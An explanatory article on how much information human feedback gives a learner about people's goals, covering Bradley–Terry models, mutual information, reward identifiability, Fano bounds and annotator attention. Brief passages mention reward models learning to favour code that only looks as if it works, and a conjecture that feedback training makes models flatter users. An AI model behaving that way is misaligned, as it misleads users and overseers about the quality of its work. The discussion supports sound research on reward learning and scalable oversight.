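# How much human feedback tells a learner about human values

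## What feedback signals are, and how their information is measured

Human feedback is the evidence people give a machine learning system about what they want it to do. Developers rely on it because they can rarely write down the goal itself. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or considerate driving, for example. Instead, people compare two outputs, score one, or do the task themselves, and a learning algorithm infers what they want from what they did. A *feedback signal* is anything a person does that a learner treats as evidence of what the person wants. An *annotator* is a person who gives feedback for training. The *intended goal* is what the annotator wants the system to pursue, which may differ from what the feedback rewards.

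How much a signal tells the learner is partly a question for information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded at Bell Laboratories in the 1940s. But Shannon deliberately set meaning aside. Philosophers, most of whom did not have AI training in mind, have since built other theories of what a signal is about and whether it has to be true.

### Labels, ratings and demonstrations

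The standard signal in training language models is the *preference label*, a record of which of two outputs a person chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists many others, including rankings, numerical ratings, yes-or-no critiques, corrections, advice about what to do next and comments in ordinary language. It also describes a framework that treats all of these as choices from a set of options.

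If an annotator rates two answers two stars out of five, the learner knows that both are poor, whereas a label on the same pair would show only which was better. But a rating depends on the annotator's private scale, so one person's two stars may be another's three.

In a demonstration, a person does the task and the learner infers the goal from their behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues say that this requires someone who can do the task well, that the learner struggles to outperform its teacher, and that the same behaviour usually fits more than one goal. People also often behave in ways they would not want a machine to copy. For example, a driver who speeds may still want a cautious self-driving car. Comparisons require less skill, since a person who cannot do a backflip can still see which of two backflips is better.

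### From labels to a reward model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to score well on a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit this function to people's judgements instead of writing it by hand. The fitted function, usually a neural network, is called a *reward model*.

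To get from labels to numbers, the learner needs a *human model*, an assumption about how a person's goals, beliefs and errors produce the feedback. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

A and B are the two outputs, ≻ means "preferred to", and the left-hand side is the probability that the annotator chooses A over B. R(A) and R(B) are the outputs' rewards, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. It is 50% when the gap is zero, 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and 90% when it is higher by 2.2. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a learner cannot tell from the labels how good an output is in absolute terms.

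Training then alternates between two phases, as Kaufmann and colleagues describe it. In the first, the developers pick pairs, collect labels and adjust the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under the formula. In the second, reinforcement learning adjusts the system until its outputs score highly on the reward model. The reward model is thus trained to predict choices within pairs, but then serves as the target for outputs that no annotator has seen. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch can lead to worse behaviour than one would expect from the labels alone. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model but keep the Bradley–Terry link between choices and rewards.

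When annotators split evenly over a pair, the model treats the two outputs as about equally good. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that an even split can also arise when one output is much better but the difference is hard to notice. The labels look the same in both cases, which is one way limited human capacity restricts the information in feedback.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

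*Entropy* measures how unpredictable a signal is. For a signal that takes each of its possible values with probability p, the formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where Σ means "add up over all the values" and the answer comes out in bits. A label that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit. If the learner can already predict the label with 90% confidence, the entropy is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits, and a label that the learner can predict with certainty has none. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, explained that information in this sense has less to do with the message a sender picks than with the range of messages the sender could have picked.

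Entropy counts noise along with everything else. A bad telephone line makes the received signal more varied, and by this measure more informative, which is absurd if one wants to know what the caller said. Weaver's remedy was to subtract the spurious part. What remains is the *mutual information*, the number of bits, on average, that one variable reveals about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

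Here X is what someone sent, Y is what arrived, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

In *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon and Weaver (1949) describe a source that sends 1,000 random binary digits a second, of which noise flips one in a hundred. The receiver gets 919 bits of information a second. This is less than the 990 digits that arrive correctly, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong, and this uncertainty removes 0.081 bits per digit. If noise flips half the digits, about 500 still arrive correctly by chance, but the receiver learns nothing, because tossing a coin for each digit would be just as accurate.

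*Channel capacity* is the most mutual information a channel can give across all the mixes of inputs the sender could use. Suppose a channel randomly flips one binary digit in ten. If the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, each digit conveys 0.53 bits, which is 1 bit minus the 0.47 bits lost to the flips. If the sender uses 1 nine times out of ten, each digit conveys only 0.21 bits, because the receiver could have guessed most of the message anyway. The even mix conveys the most, so the capacity is 0.53 bits per digit.

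### A coding assistant and two goals

Suppose a person labels pairs of answers from a coding assistant. The learner has narrowed the intended goal to two equally likely candidates: the person wants code that works, or the person wants code that looks as if it works. The learner therefore has 1 bit left to learn about the goal.

In an ordinary pair, one answer runs and reads cleanly and the other has an obvious syntax error, so both goals predict the same choice. Because the interface shuffles the answers, "first" and "second" are equally likely to anyone who hasn't seen them, and the label has 1 bit of entropy. That bit is about the order in which the interface showed the answers. Each label has the same probability under both goals, so it leaves the learner's odds unchanged and carries 0 bits about the goal. Xing proves a related result for inattentive annotators, that a label can be as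 random as possible while carrying almost no information about the difference in reward.

In other pairs, the goals favour different answers. For example, one answer handles every input but is ugly and has no comments, while the other is tidy and well documented but fails silently on an empty file. Suppose the annotator chooses the answer that their actual goal favours 90% of the time. This is the channel with one error in ten, so the label supplies about 0.53 bits about the goal and moves the learner's odds from even to nine to one. If the annotator's errors are independent, a second pair of the same kind adds only 0.21 bits, because the learner can already partly predict the second label.

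Pairs that separate the two goals may be rare. If one in ten does, a first label provides an average of 0.1 × 0.53, or about 0.05 bits, of information about the person's goal. A thousand labels could have 1,000 bits of entropy in total, but at most 1 bit could be about which goal the person has.

A learner can look for pairs whose labels would help it distinguish between the possible goals. Researchers call this active learning, and they use mutual information to choose the pairs. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a method that selects the pair whose label is expected to reveal the most about the reward model's parameters. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot uses the same principle to choose two movements to show a person. Before each comparison, the robot also needs an assumption about which features of the movements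 the person will attend to. A different assumption would change the number of bits calculated for the same pair.

The 0.53 bits in the coding example also depend on assumptions of this sort. If an annotator chooses the wrong answer 90% of the time, the mutual information is still 0.53 bits, because a learner that knew this could reverse every label. But a learner that expects the annotator to be right 90% of the time would usually end up favouring the wrong goal by nine to one. If the person wants short code, which is neither of the two goals the learner is considering, the learner's calculation still gives 0.53 bits.

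Mutual information can also describe a whole data set. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use it to measure how much a learned reward function conveys about the true one. They prove that a k-bit message from the designer can convey at most k bits about the true reward, so 10,000 two-way labels can convey at most 10,000 bits. The coding example suggests how far below this limit real labels might fall. They also argue that a fixed objective based on outcomes would need an impractically large number of bits to be safe for a very capable agent to pursue. The total number of bits doesn't show which parts of the true reward they describe, so a reward model could hold thousands of bits about how someone likes their variables named and none about whether the code should work.

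### What the bits are about

Weaver saw this gap early and divided the problems of communication into three levels. The technical problem is how accurately the symbols are transmitted, the semantic problem is how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and the effectiveness problem is whether the received meaning influences conduct in the desired way. These levels carry over fairly naturally to AI training. The technical problem is whether the database recorded the click correctly, the semantic problem is whether the reward model learned from the click what the annotator meant by it, and the effectiveness problem is whether the finished assistant then writes the code that the person wanted.

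Shannon's mathematics applies first to the technical level. Weaver thought it also mattered for the other two levels, since neither can use more accuracy than the technical level provides. Capacity therefore limits what feedback can teach, but even a database that records every click correctly may leave the learner with two equally likely goals. More of the same signal will not always help. Weaver imagined a Mr. Y who asks whether Mr. X understands him and hears "Certainly, I do", though Mr. X may not have understood that question either.

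The number of bits in an answer depends little on its content. *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a "yes" to a question where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The "yes" carries one bit whether the question was about a car's headlights or a proposal of marriage, and nearly all the content is in the question. A preference label is like that "yes", but the data usually omit the question the annotator had in mind, which might have been "which of these works?" or "which of these looks better?"

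Signals can also have meaning in more than one way. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished *natural* from *non-natural meaning*. "Those spots mean measles" is an example of natural meaning, because if the patient does not have measles, the spots did not mean measles. "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full" is an example of non-natural meaning, because the rings still mean this when the conductor is mistaken and half the seats are empty. Grice traced non-natural meaning to intention. Roughly, a person means something by a signal when they intend it to affect an audience partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention. Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, draw a matching distinction between natural information, which rests on reliable correlation, and non-natural information, which in the case of the bell rests on convention. They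 class Shannon's notion of information as neither, because it concerns the probability of signals and not their meaning.

None of these philosophers discusses preference labels, but a label seems to have both kinds of meaning they distinguish. The annotator has read an instruction such as "choose the better answer" and clicks to report a verdict, much as the conductor rings the bell. The click is also a symptom of what the annotator wanted, noticed and had time to check. Suppose that a hurried annotator misses the bug and picks the broken program. The label is then false as a report that the broken program is better, but as a symptom it correctly indicates that the program looked better to someone in a hurry. The database entry and its entropy are the same on both readings. But a learner that treats the label as a report shifts towards the hypothesis "wants code that looks as if it works",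 while one that treats it as a symptom of haste may hardly update at all.

Mutual information measures how much a label reveals about a goal, but only after someone has specified how goals give rise to labels. Shannon's theory takes that relationship as given. How much a signal reveals about the intended goal therefore depends on this relationship as well as on the number of bits.

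## The view that feedback is a noisy measurement of what people want

Many researchers in reward learning, which infers reward functions from feedback, treat that feedback like readings from an imprecise thermometer. Any one reading may be wrong, but hotter water usually gives higher readings than cooler water, so enough readings will show which is hotter. On this view, people similarly choose better options more often than worse ones, so if their errors are independent, enough feedback should recover the intended goal.

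This doesn't require very accurate annotators. Suppose they pick the better of two answers only 60% of the time. A single label is weak evidence, but the majority of 101 independent labels on that pair will be right about 98% of the time. The learner doesn't need 101 labels on every pair, because a reward model generalizes from one pair to similar ones. If annotators tend to prefer programs that handle empty files, that tendency will show up across thousands of programs, even if many individual labels are wrong.

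Under this view, the more a person wants an outcome, the more likely they are to choose it. This also specifies the relationship between goals and signals, which Shannon's theory takes as given.

### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply this idea to almost anything a person does around a robot. They treat each signal as a choice, even when the person did not think of it as one. To interpret the signal, the learner needs to know what options the person had and what robot behaviour each option corresponds to. They describe behaviour as a *trajectory*, the sequence of states a system passes through and actions it takes. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

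P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

Here ψ(c) is the trajectory that option c corresponds to, r gives that trajectory's reward, and the sum runs over all the options c′. β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the trajectories the person could have shown, although nobody lists them. With an off switch, the options are leaving it alone, which corresponds to whatever the robot was going to do, and pressing it, which corresponds to the robot's trajectory so far followed by standing still. A press is therefore a comparison between stopping and carrying on.

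Suppose that β = 1 and that standing still has a reward of 0. If the robot is about to break a vase, which has a reward of −3, the person presses the switch 95% of the time. If it is about to do something mildly useful, with a reward of 1, they press it 27% of the time. A press therefore raises the odds that the robot was about to break the vase, rather than do the useful thing, by a factor of about 3.5.

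How much a choice reveals depends on the alternatives. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to get past a rug. If a person compares two routes to the same destination and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns about the rug but not about the destination. If the person demonstrates a route around the rug, the robot also learns that they want it to reach the destination, because they could have shown a route that ended somewhere else. But the robot has to guess what the alternatives were. If the person didn't know about a shortcut, for example, the robot may wrongly conclude that they dislike it.

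The exponential form comes from assuming as little as possible about how a person chooses. Suppose the learner knows only how far the person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Jeon and colleagues show that the formula above is the highest-entropy distribution consistent with this fact, so it adds no other assumption. A larger average shortfall gives a lower β. The derivation makes the formula a reasonable default, but it isn't evidence that people make errors in this pattern.

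Putting all signals in the same form makes them easy to combine. If they are independent given the reward, the learner can multiply their probabilities. A robot could then combine demonstrations from its training with a press of its off switch months later.

### What unlimited feedback would leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines what a learner could work out from unlimited feedback. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it. Usually the data would only narrow it down to a group of possible reward functions, in which case it is *partially identifiable*.

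To find the groups, Skalse and colleagues consider what unlimited data from a given source, such as noisy comparisons, would look like under each possible reward function. Two reward functions belong to the same group if they would produce identical data. The groups divide up, or *partition*, the set of reward functions. A learner with unlimited data can identify which group contains the true reward function, but not which member of the group it is.

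They then use the partitions to rank the sources by ambiguity. For example, comparisons are no more ambiguous than demonstrations if comparisons can distinguish every pair of reward functions that demonstrations can. Some pairs of sources can't be ranked, because each distinguishes reward functions that the other doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

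The same method shows whether the leftover ambiguity matters for a particular use. A use *tolerates* the ambiguity if every reward function in a group would lead to the same result, so the learner can safely pick any of them.

Suppose a coding assistant's answers can be broken, working but untidy, or working and tidy. One candidate reward function scores these 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 1 and 10. An annotator who never makes mistakes would rank the answers in the same order under both, so even unlimited rankings from this annotator could not show which function is right. This doesn't matter if the assistant only has to pick the best of several finished answers. But suppose it has a working but untidy program and can attempt a rewrite, which produces a tidy program 30% of the time and a broken one 70% of the time. Leaving the program alone is worth 1 under both functions, while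 the rewrite is worth an average of 0.6 under the first and 3 under the second, so the assistant can't work out from the rankings whether to attempt it.

### Why noise can reveal strength of preference

Labels from an annotator who makes mistakes can settle this question. With β = 1, the annotator chooses the tidy program over the untidy one 73% of the time if the gap in reward is 1, and 99.99% of the time if the gap is 9. The learner can therefore use how often the annotator chooses the untidy program to estimate the gap, and so how much the annotator cares about tidiness. Perfect labels would reveal only the order of the rewards, because the annotator would choose the tidy program every time, whatever the size of the gap.

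Skalse and colleagues point out that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on one pair in ten, the error rate is the same for large and small gaps, so the learner can't infer strength of preference from it. Even when the formula is right, large gaps are hard to measure. A gap of 9 produces about one error in 8,100 labels and a gap of 10 about one in 22,000, so a learner would need tens of thousands of labels to distinguish them. The learner also has to know β, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

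### Potential shaping

One kind of ambiguity survives in many sources of feedback. *Potential shaping* changes when a system receives reward without changing which behaviour is best. It assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each state and replaces the reward R for a step from state s to state s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

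Suppose a delivery robot can go from its depot to a customer through a park or by road. Let γ = 0.9, and let the park have a potential of 10 and everywhere else a potential of 0.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to park | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Park to customer | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Depot to road | 2 | 2 |
| Road to customer | 5 | 5 |
| **Total through the park** | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |
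| **Total by road** | 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 | 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 |

Shaping has moved the reward for the park route from the second step to the first, but both totals are unchanged. Under either reward function, someone comparing complete routes would give the same labels, and someone demonstrating the best route would go through the park. If the depot had a potential of 4, both totals would fall by 4 and the gap between them would still be 2.5. A learner cannot recover this constant from Bradley–Terry labels on whole outputs.

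Comparing parts of routes would distinguish the two reward functions. Under the original function, the first step onto the road is better than the first step into the park, by 2 to 0, but under the shaped function the step into the park is better, by 9 to 2.

### What each kind of feedback determines

Skalse and colleagues prove what ambiguity about the reward remains after unlimited feedback of several kinds. The table covers the case where demonstrations include every state and annotators can compare trajectory fragments, including fragments of different lengths. None of these kinds of feedback reveals the reward for a step that is impossible in the environment.

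| Feedback | What else it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including potential shaping and changes of scale |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible results |
| Noiseless comparisons | At least the scale of the rewards; in some environments, everything except their order and which of them are zero |
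| Noisy comparisons | Nothing |

A *noisily rational* demonstrator follows the exponential formula to choose each action, so better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur. As with noisy labels, a learner can infer more from these demonstrations than from perfect ones, because the frequency of each mistake indicates how serious it is. If annotators compare only complete trajectories from the starting point, noisy comparisons also do not determine the constant in the delivery example or the rewards for steps the system can never reach.

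Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the system will work in the environment where it was trained. Optimal demonstrations leave more ambiguity about the reward than almost any other source, but they are enough to find an optimal way to behave. Noisily rational demonstrations and noisy comparisons are also enough. Noiseless comparisons may not be, because they can fail to show whether a gamble such as the coding assistant's rewrite is worth taking. Skalse and colleagues add that real training often stops short of the optimum, so developers may also want the learned reward to correctly rank imperfect ways of behaving.

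### When the environment changes

Suppose that in training, a robot that crosses a bridge delivers a dry parcel half the time and a wet one half the time. The true reward is 10 for a dry parcel and −10 for a wet one, so crossing is worth 0 on average. A reward function that gives −10 for dry and 10 for wet has the same average, and even unlimited demonstrations from a noisily rational person could not distinguish the two. Then someone puts a roof on the bridge, and 90% of parcels stay dry. Crossing is now worth 8 under the true reward and −8 under the other, so a robot that had learned the wrong one would avoid the bridge.

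Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's effects differ between training and deployment, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits the training data perfectly and gives the action that average reward in deployment. The result covers demonstrations and other data that depend only on each action's average reward, and it assumes that reward can depend on an action's result as well as on the action itself. Comparing a dry delivery with a wet one would avoid the problem in this example, because the annotator would see the results separately. Potential shaping is harmless here too, because it preserves the best behaviour however the environment changes.

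Feedback from several environments can remove some of the ambiguity. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave several reward functions possible. Its method first selects environments that rule out different reward functions, then selects feedback within each. In new environments, the resulting behaviour was closer to optimal than when the same amount of feedback was spread uniformly.

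The intended use also affects which questions a learner should ask. A learner that chooses questions for their mutual information with the reward model's parameters may ask about parameters that don't affect behaviour. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, instead chose questions that would narrow the possible rewards down to a group that all lead to similar behaviour. In simulations, this method was up to 85% better at learning rewards that transferred to new settings, such as from one robot arm to another.

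### Which kind of feedback is most informative

Which type of feedback is most informative depends partly on how much of it there is. Larian and colleagues measured how many reward functions remained possible after different kinds of error-free feedback. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations narrowed the possibilities most, because each one rules out many alternatives. With unlimited data, comparisons narrowed them most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Jeon and colleagues had found a similar pattern in grid worlds, which are simple simulated environments made of squares. Demonstrations worked best at first, when the learner knew little, and comparisons worked better later, for fine-tuning.

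Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, consider robots meant to learn many different skills, such as running and jumping. They prove that the chance of a comparison giving the learner information about a relevant skill falls roughly in proportion to the number of types of behaviour. The chance doesn't fall in this way if annotators instead name the behaviour they see.

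In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested six types of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and highway driving. The types included comparisons, demonstrations and ratings from 1 to 10. Other types matched or beat comparisons. Descriptions, which score a group of similar situations, generally did best, although the researchers note that descriptions would be hard to collect from real people. When they added noise, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their accuracy than those learned from descriptions.

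They also found only a weak relationship between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the trained system performed. A simulated humanoid trained on a reward that correlated poorly with the true one did nearly as well as an expert. This fits Skalse and colleagues' point that quite different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. But a four-legged robot trained on a reward that correlated highly with the true one performed poorly.

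### What combining feedback adds

When Metz and colleagues averaged the separately trained reward models from all six types, the result matched the best single type for one running robot but was no better than the average single type for a walking one. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) instead fitted one reward model to comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops together, with a separate human model for each type. They scored the trained systems on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the performance of a system trained on the true reward. Using all four types gave scores of 95 to 100 in three grid worlds, while the best single type in each scored 78 to 95.

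Much of this gain may come from having more feedback. The combined model had 385 pieces of feedback in each grid world, and a model trained only on comparisons had 64. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which every model had 64 pieces in total:

| Grid world | Best single type | Demonstrations and ratings | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 61.6 | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Sparse | 70.0 | 88.2 | 52.9 |
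| Trap | 74.5 | 55.5 | 46.3 |

With the same amount of feedback, using all four types gave no clear advantage in any of these environments and did worse than the best single type in two. Demonstrations and ratings together did much better than any single type in the cliff world, which suggests that they supplied different information. In the trap world, however, the same pair did worse than comparisons alone. These are averages over ten runs that varied widely, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that combining types helps when each provides information the others lack, and that splitting a small amount of feedback among all the available types can make it less useful.

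### The assumption of a correct human model

All these guarantees assume that the human model is correct. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real demonstrations are rarely optimal or noisily rational in exactly the way the mathematics requires. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong human model, a robot could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. The experiments above don't test how well the models describe people, because they all used simulated annotators.

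To test what happens when a learner misjudges the amount of noise, Baur and colleagues made the simulated comparisons almost random while the learner still assumed a reliable annotator. In the sparse grid world, the score of a learner with only comparisons fell from 80 to 20. The score of a learner that also had accurate demonstrations, ratings and stops fell only from 100 to 90. But the other types of feedback could not make up for bad demonstrations, and corrupting those lowered the score of the learner with all four types to 50. The errors in these tests were mostly random. Systematic errors, such as always missing the same kind of bug, would not average out the way the thermometer comparison suggests.

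The model of how people give feedback also affects what a learner can identify from it. A person comparing two trajectories might add up the reward in each, or might judge how far each falls short of the best decisions available. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites earlier work that found the reward easier to identify if people judge by the shortfall. A theorem that assumes one way of judging is not evidence that people judge that way, so a learner needs some other reason to believe it.

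There may also be no true reward function to find. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) raises this possibility for outputs that people can judge only by subjective and perhaps inconsistent preferences, such as matters of taste. A learner could still fit a reward function to labels based on these preferences, and more labels would make the fit more precise, but the result would not measure a goal that the annotators already had.

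## The view that limited human capacity restricts what feedback can carry

Some researchers doubt that developers can always make up for noisy human feedback by collecting more of it. Annotators have limited time, attention and expertise, and a click conveys little of what they think. These researchers treat the annotator as a communication channel with limited capacity and ask how much information about the intended goal it can carry.

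### A floor under the learner's error

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, divides feedback into two stages. A person first judges a case according to their values, then expresses that judgement as a click, a rating or a comment. Each stage has its own capacity, and feedback can convey no more than the smaller of the two. Suppose someone's judgement reflects 6 bits about what they want. If they can only click on one of two answers, at most 1 bit reaches the learner. A written paragraph has room for hundreds of bits, but it can't contain more than 6 bits about what they want. Cao thinks judgement is usually the tighter limit. This is less clear for preference labels, because the click alone limits each one to 1 bit.

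Cao then uses Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to work out how often the learner must go wrong. If the intended goal is one of M equally likely candidates and the signal conveys at most C bits about it, then

P(error) ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 candidates, log₂ M is 10. A 1-bit signal leaves the learner wrong at least 80% of the time, and a 4-bit signal at least 50% of the time. To reduce the error rate to 10%, the signal must convey at least 8 bits. With about a million candidates, log₂ M is 20 and the minimum error rate for a 4-bit signal rises to 75%.

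The true error rate can be much higher than the floor. If a 4-bit signal shows only which of 16 equal groups the goal belongs to, the learner has to guess among the 64 candidates in that group and will be wrong 98% of the time. But a signal that identifies the goal 40% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing also conveys 4 bits on average, and the learner is wrong only about 60% of the time.

The formula isn't useful for two candidates, because its floor on the error rate is never above zero. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) gives a version that is, in which the entropy of the learner's error must be at least 1 bit minus the information received. In the earlier coding example, a label supplied 0.53 bits about which of two goals the person had. The entropy must be at least 0.47 bits, so the error rate must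 be at least 10%. The annotator's error rate was also 10%, so the learner can't do better than to trust the label.

Cao's full bound also accounts for how serious each mistake is. Suppose a learner must infer a person's ranking of five answers. There are 120 possible rankings, so with a 2-bit signal the learner must get the ranking wrong at least 57% of the time. But a wrong ranking might differ from the right one on only one of the ten pairs, so the bound guarantees only that the learner misorders at least about 6% of pairs on average.

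### Whether more labels can cross the floor

The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot take a learner below the floor. Whether this is right depends on what the labels are about. In the proof, every task has its own randomly chosen goal, and the learner gets one signal about it. The learner can use labels from other tasks to interpret that signal, but not to recover what it leaves out. Similarly, a new user's one-line request could fit several things the user might want, even if the assistant has seen millions of other requests.

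Reward learning, however, usually uses thousands of labels to learn a single reward function. If annotators' errors are independent, the labels together can provide up to the sum of the information each provides separately, as Scarlett and Cevher explain. The formula for n labels then has nC in place of C. If each label supplies half a bit about which of 1,024 goals is the right one, the floor on the probability of error is 85% after one label, 40% after ten and zero after 18.

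Even with a floor of zero, the learner succeeds only if the labels come from pairs that separate the remaining candidates. But when many labels concern one goal, a low capacity per label increases the number of labels needed without making success impossible. Cao's conclusion holds only for goals about which the learner receives a single signal.

Cao also suggests that once a learner has learned everything the feedback conveys about people's values, further training fits the quirks of the feedback instead. This might help explain why models trained on human feedback tend to flatter their users. This is still a conjecture, and Cao lists measuring real annotators' capacities as future work.

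### Distinctions that a person cannot make

Additional labels don't help if annotators can't perceive a difference at all. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, studies how an agent's memory limits the distinctions it can make. Two histories of observations count as the same for an agent if no strategy that fits in its memory would lead to different observations afterwards. In one small simulated environment, an agent with 16 memory states could distinguish 781 classes of history, compared with 289 for an agent with one state.

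For the weaker agent to act as the stronger one intends, the stronger one must send enough information to separate the classes that the weaker one merges. If all classes are equally common, this takes log₂ 781 − log₂ 289, or about 1.4 bits per step. Nixon proves that below such a threshold, the weaker agent must sometimes confuse histories that the stronger one would treat differently, whatever code they use. The requirement is lower when some classes are much more common than others. Nixon estimates it at 0.08 bits per step in the same environment if the agents follow near-optimal strategies.

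Nixon applies the idea to RLHF, with the AI as the stronger party, and predicts that alignment gets harder as the gap in capacity grows. But nobody can yet count the classes that a person or a language model distinguishes, so the prediction is not yet quantitative. The theorem also concerns messages from the stronger party to the weaker one, so it fits an AI explaining its code to an annotator better than the annotator's labels, which go the other way.

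### An attention multiplier and a default

An annotator's capacity may also vary from one pair to the next, because some differences are easier to notice than others. Xing builds this into the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(η + βΔ)))

Δ is the gap in reward between A and B that the annotator would find after considering everything relevant. The *attention multiplier* β measures how strongly this gap affects the choice. The *default* η is a pull towards one answer regardless of the gap, such as a habit of choosing whichever answer comes first. When β = 1 and η = 0, the model reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. β has the same role as in Jeon and colleagues' formula, but here can differ between pairs.

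The idea comes from the economic theory of *rational inattention*, in which people gather information only as long as it seems worth the effort. Xing shows that, for an idealised chooser, β is 1 divided by the effort needed to get information, so doubling the effort halves β. Xing treats the formula as a simplified description of real labels and doesn't claim that they follow exactly from the theory.

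Suppose one program is better than another by 2.2. An attentive annotator, with β = 1, chooses it 90% of the time. If the weaker program's only fault is a bug that appears when a file is empty, β might be 0.1, and the annotator chooses the better program only 55% of the time. An attentive annotator would choose it equally often if the gap were only 0.22, so a reward model trained on the assumption of full attention would give the bug only a small penalty. Xing considers this especially dangerous for alignment, because a subtly harmful output may look almost as good as a harmless one.

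### What inattention costs

When attention is low and there is no default, a label carries about

I ≈ β² Var(Δ) / (8 ln 2)

bits of information about the reward gap. Var(Δ) is the variance of the gap, which measures how uncertain the learner is about it beforehand. Because β is squared, halving the annotator's attention cuts the information to about a quarter.

For example, suppose the learner assigns equal probability to a gap of 1 and a gap of −1, so either program is equally likely to be better. A label from an attentive annotator supplies 0.16 bits. At a tenth of the attention, it supplies 0.0018 bits, about 90 times less. With full attention, the majority of 11 independent labels is right 95% of the time. With a tenth of the attention, it takes about 1,100 labels to reach the same accuracy. Xing proves that no method of analysing the labels can avoid this kind of increase, and if β is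 zero, no number of labels is enough.

Xing also derives a version of Fano's bound in which information adds up across labels. In this version, as in the calculation above, more labels can lower the floor, but each label adds only as much information as the annotator's attention allows.

A learner that requests labels for the pairs it is most uncertain about may keep returning to pairs whose differences annotators can't see. Developers might do better to make those differences visible. If a tool ran both programs on an empty file and showed the annotator the results, β might rise from 0.1 to 1, and one label in the example above would then provide as much information as about 90 did before. Xing sees this as a target for *scalable oversight*, the study of how to help people judge work they could not judge well unaided.

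### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can lead to wrong rankings as well as slower learning. In Xing's three-item example, annotators usually choose the better item in each pair, but a Bradley–Terry reward model still ranks the items wrongly.

Suppose programs A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A is the best, but it has an unusual structure that makes it hard to compare with anything else. B and C are identical except for one line, so annotators easily see that B is better. Nobody has a default. The table uses one set of numbers that fits Xing's example:

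| Comparison | True gap | Attention | Annotators choose the first | Fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.2 | 55% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.1 | 55% | 63% |
| B against C | 1 | 1 | 73% | 65% |

The reward model gives A a score of about 0.52, B about 0.63 and C zero, so it ranks B first. If each pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks items by their overall share of wins. A wins 55% of its comparisons, while B wins 45% against A and 73% against C, an average of 59%. B ranks first because its advantage over C is easy to see. More labels of the same kind would only make the learner more confident in the wrong ranking.

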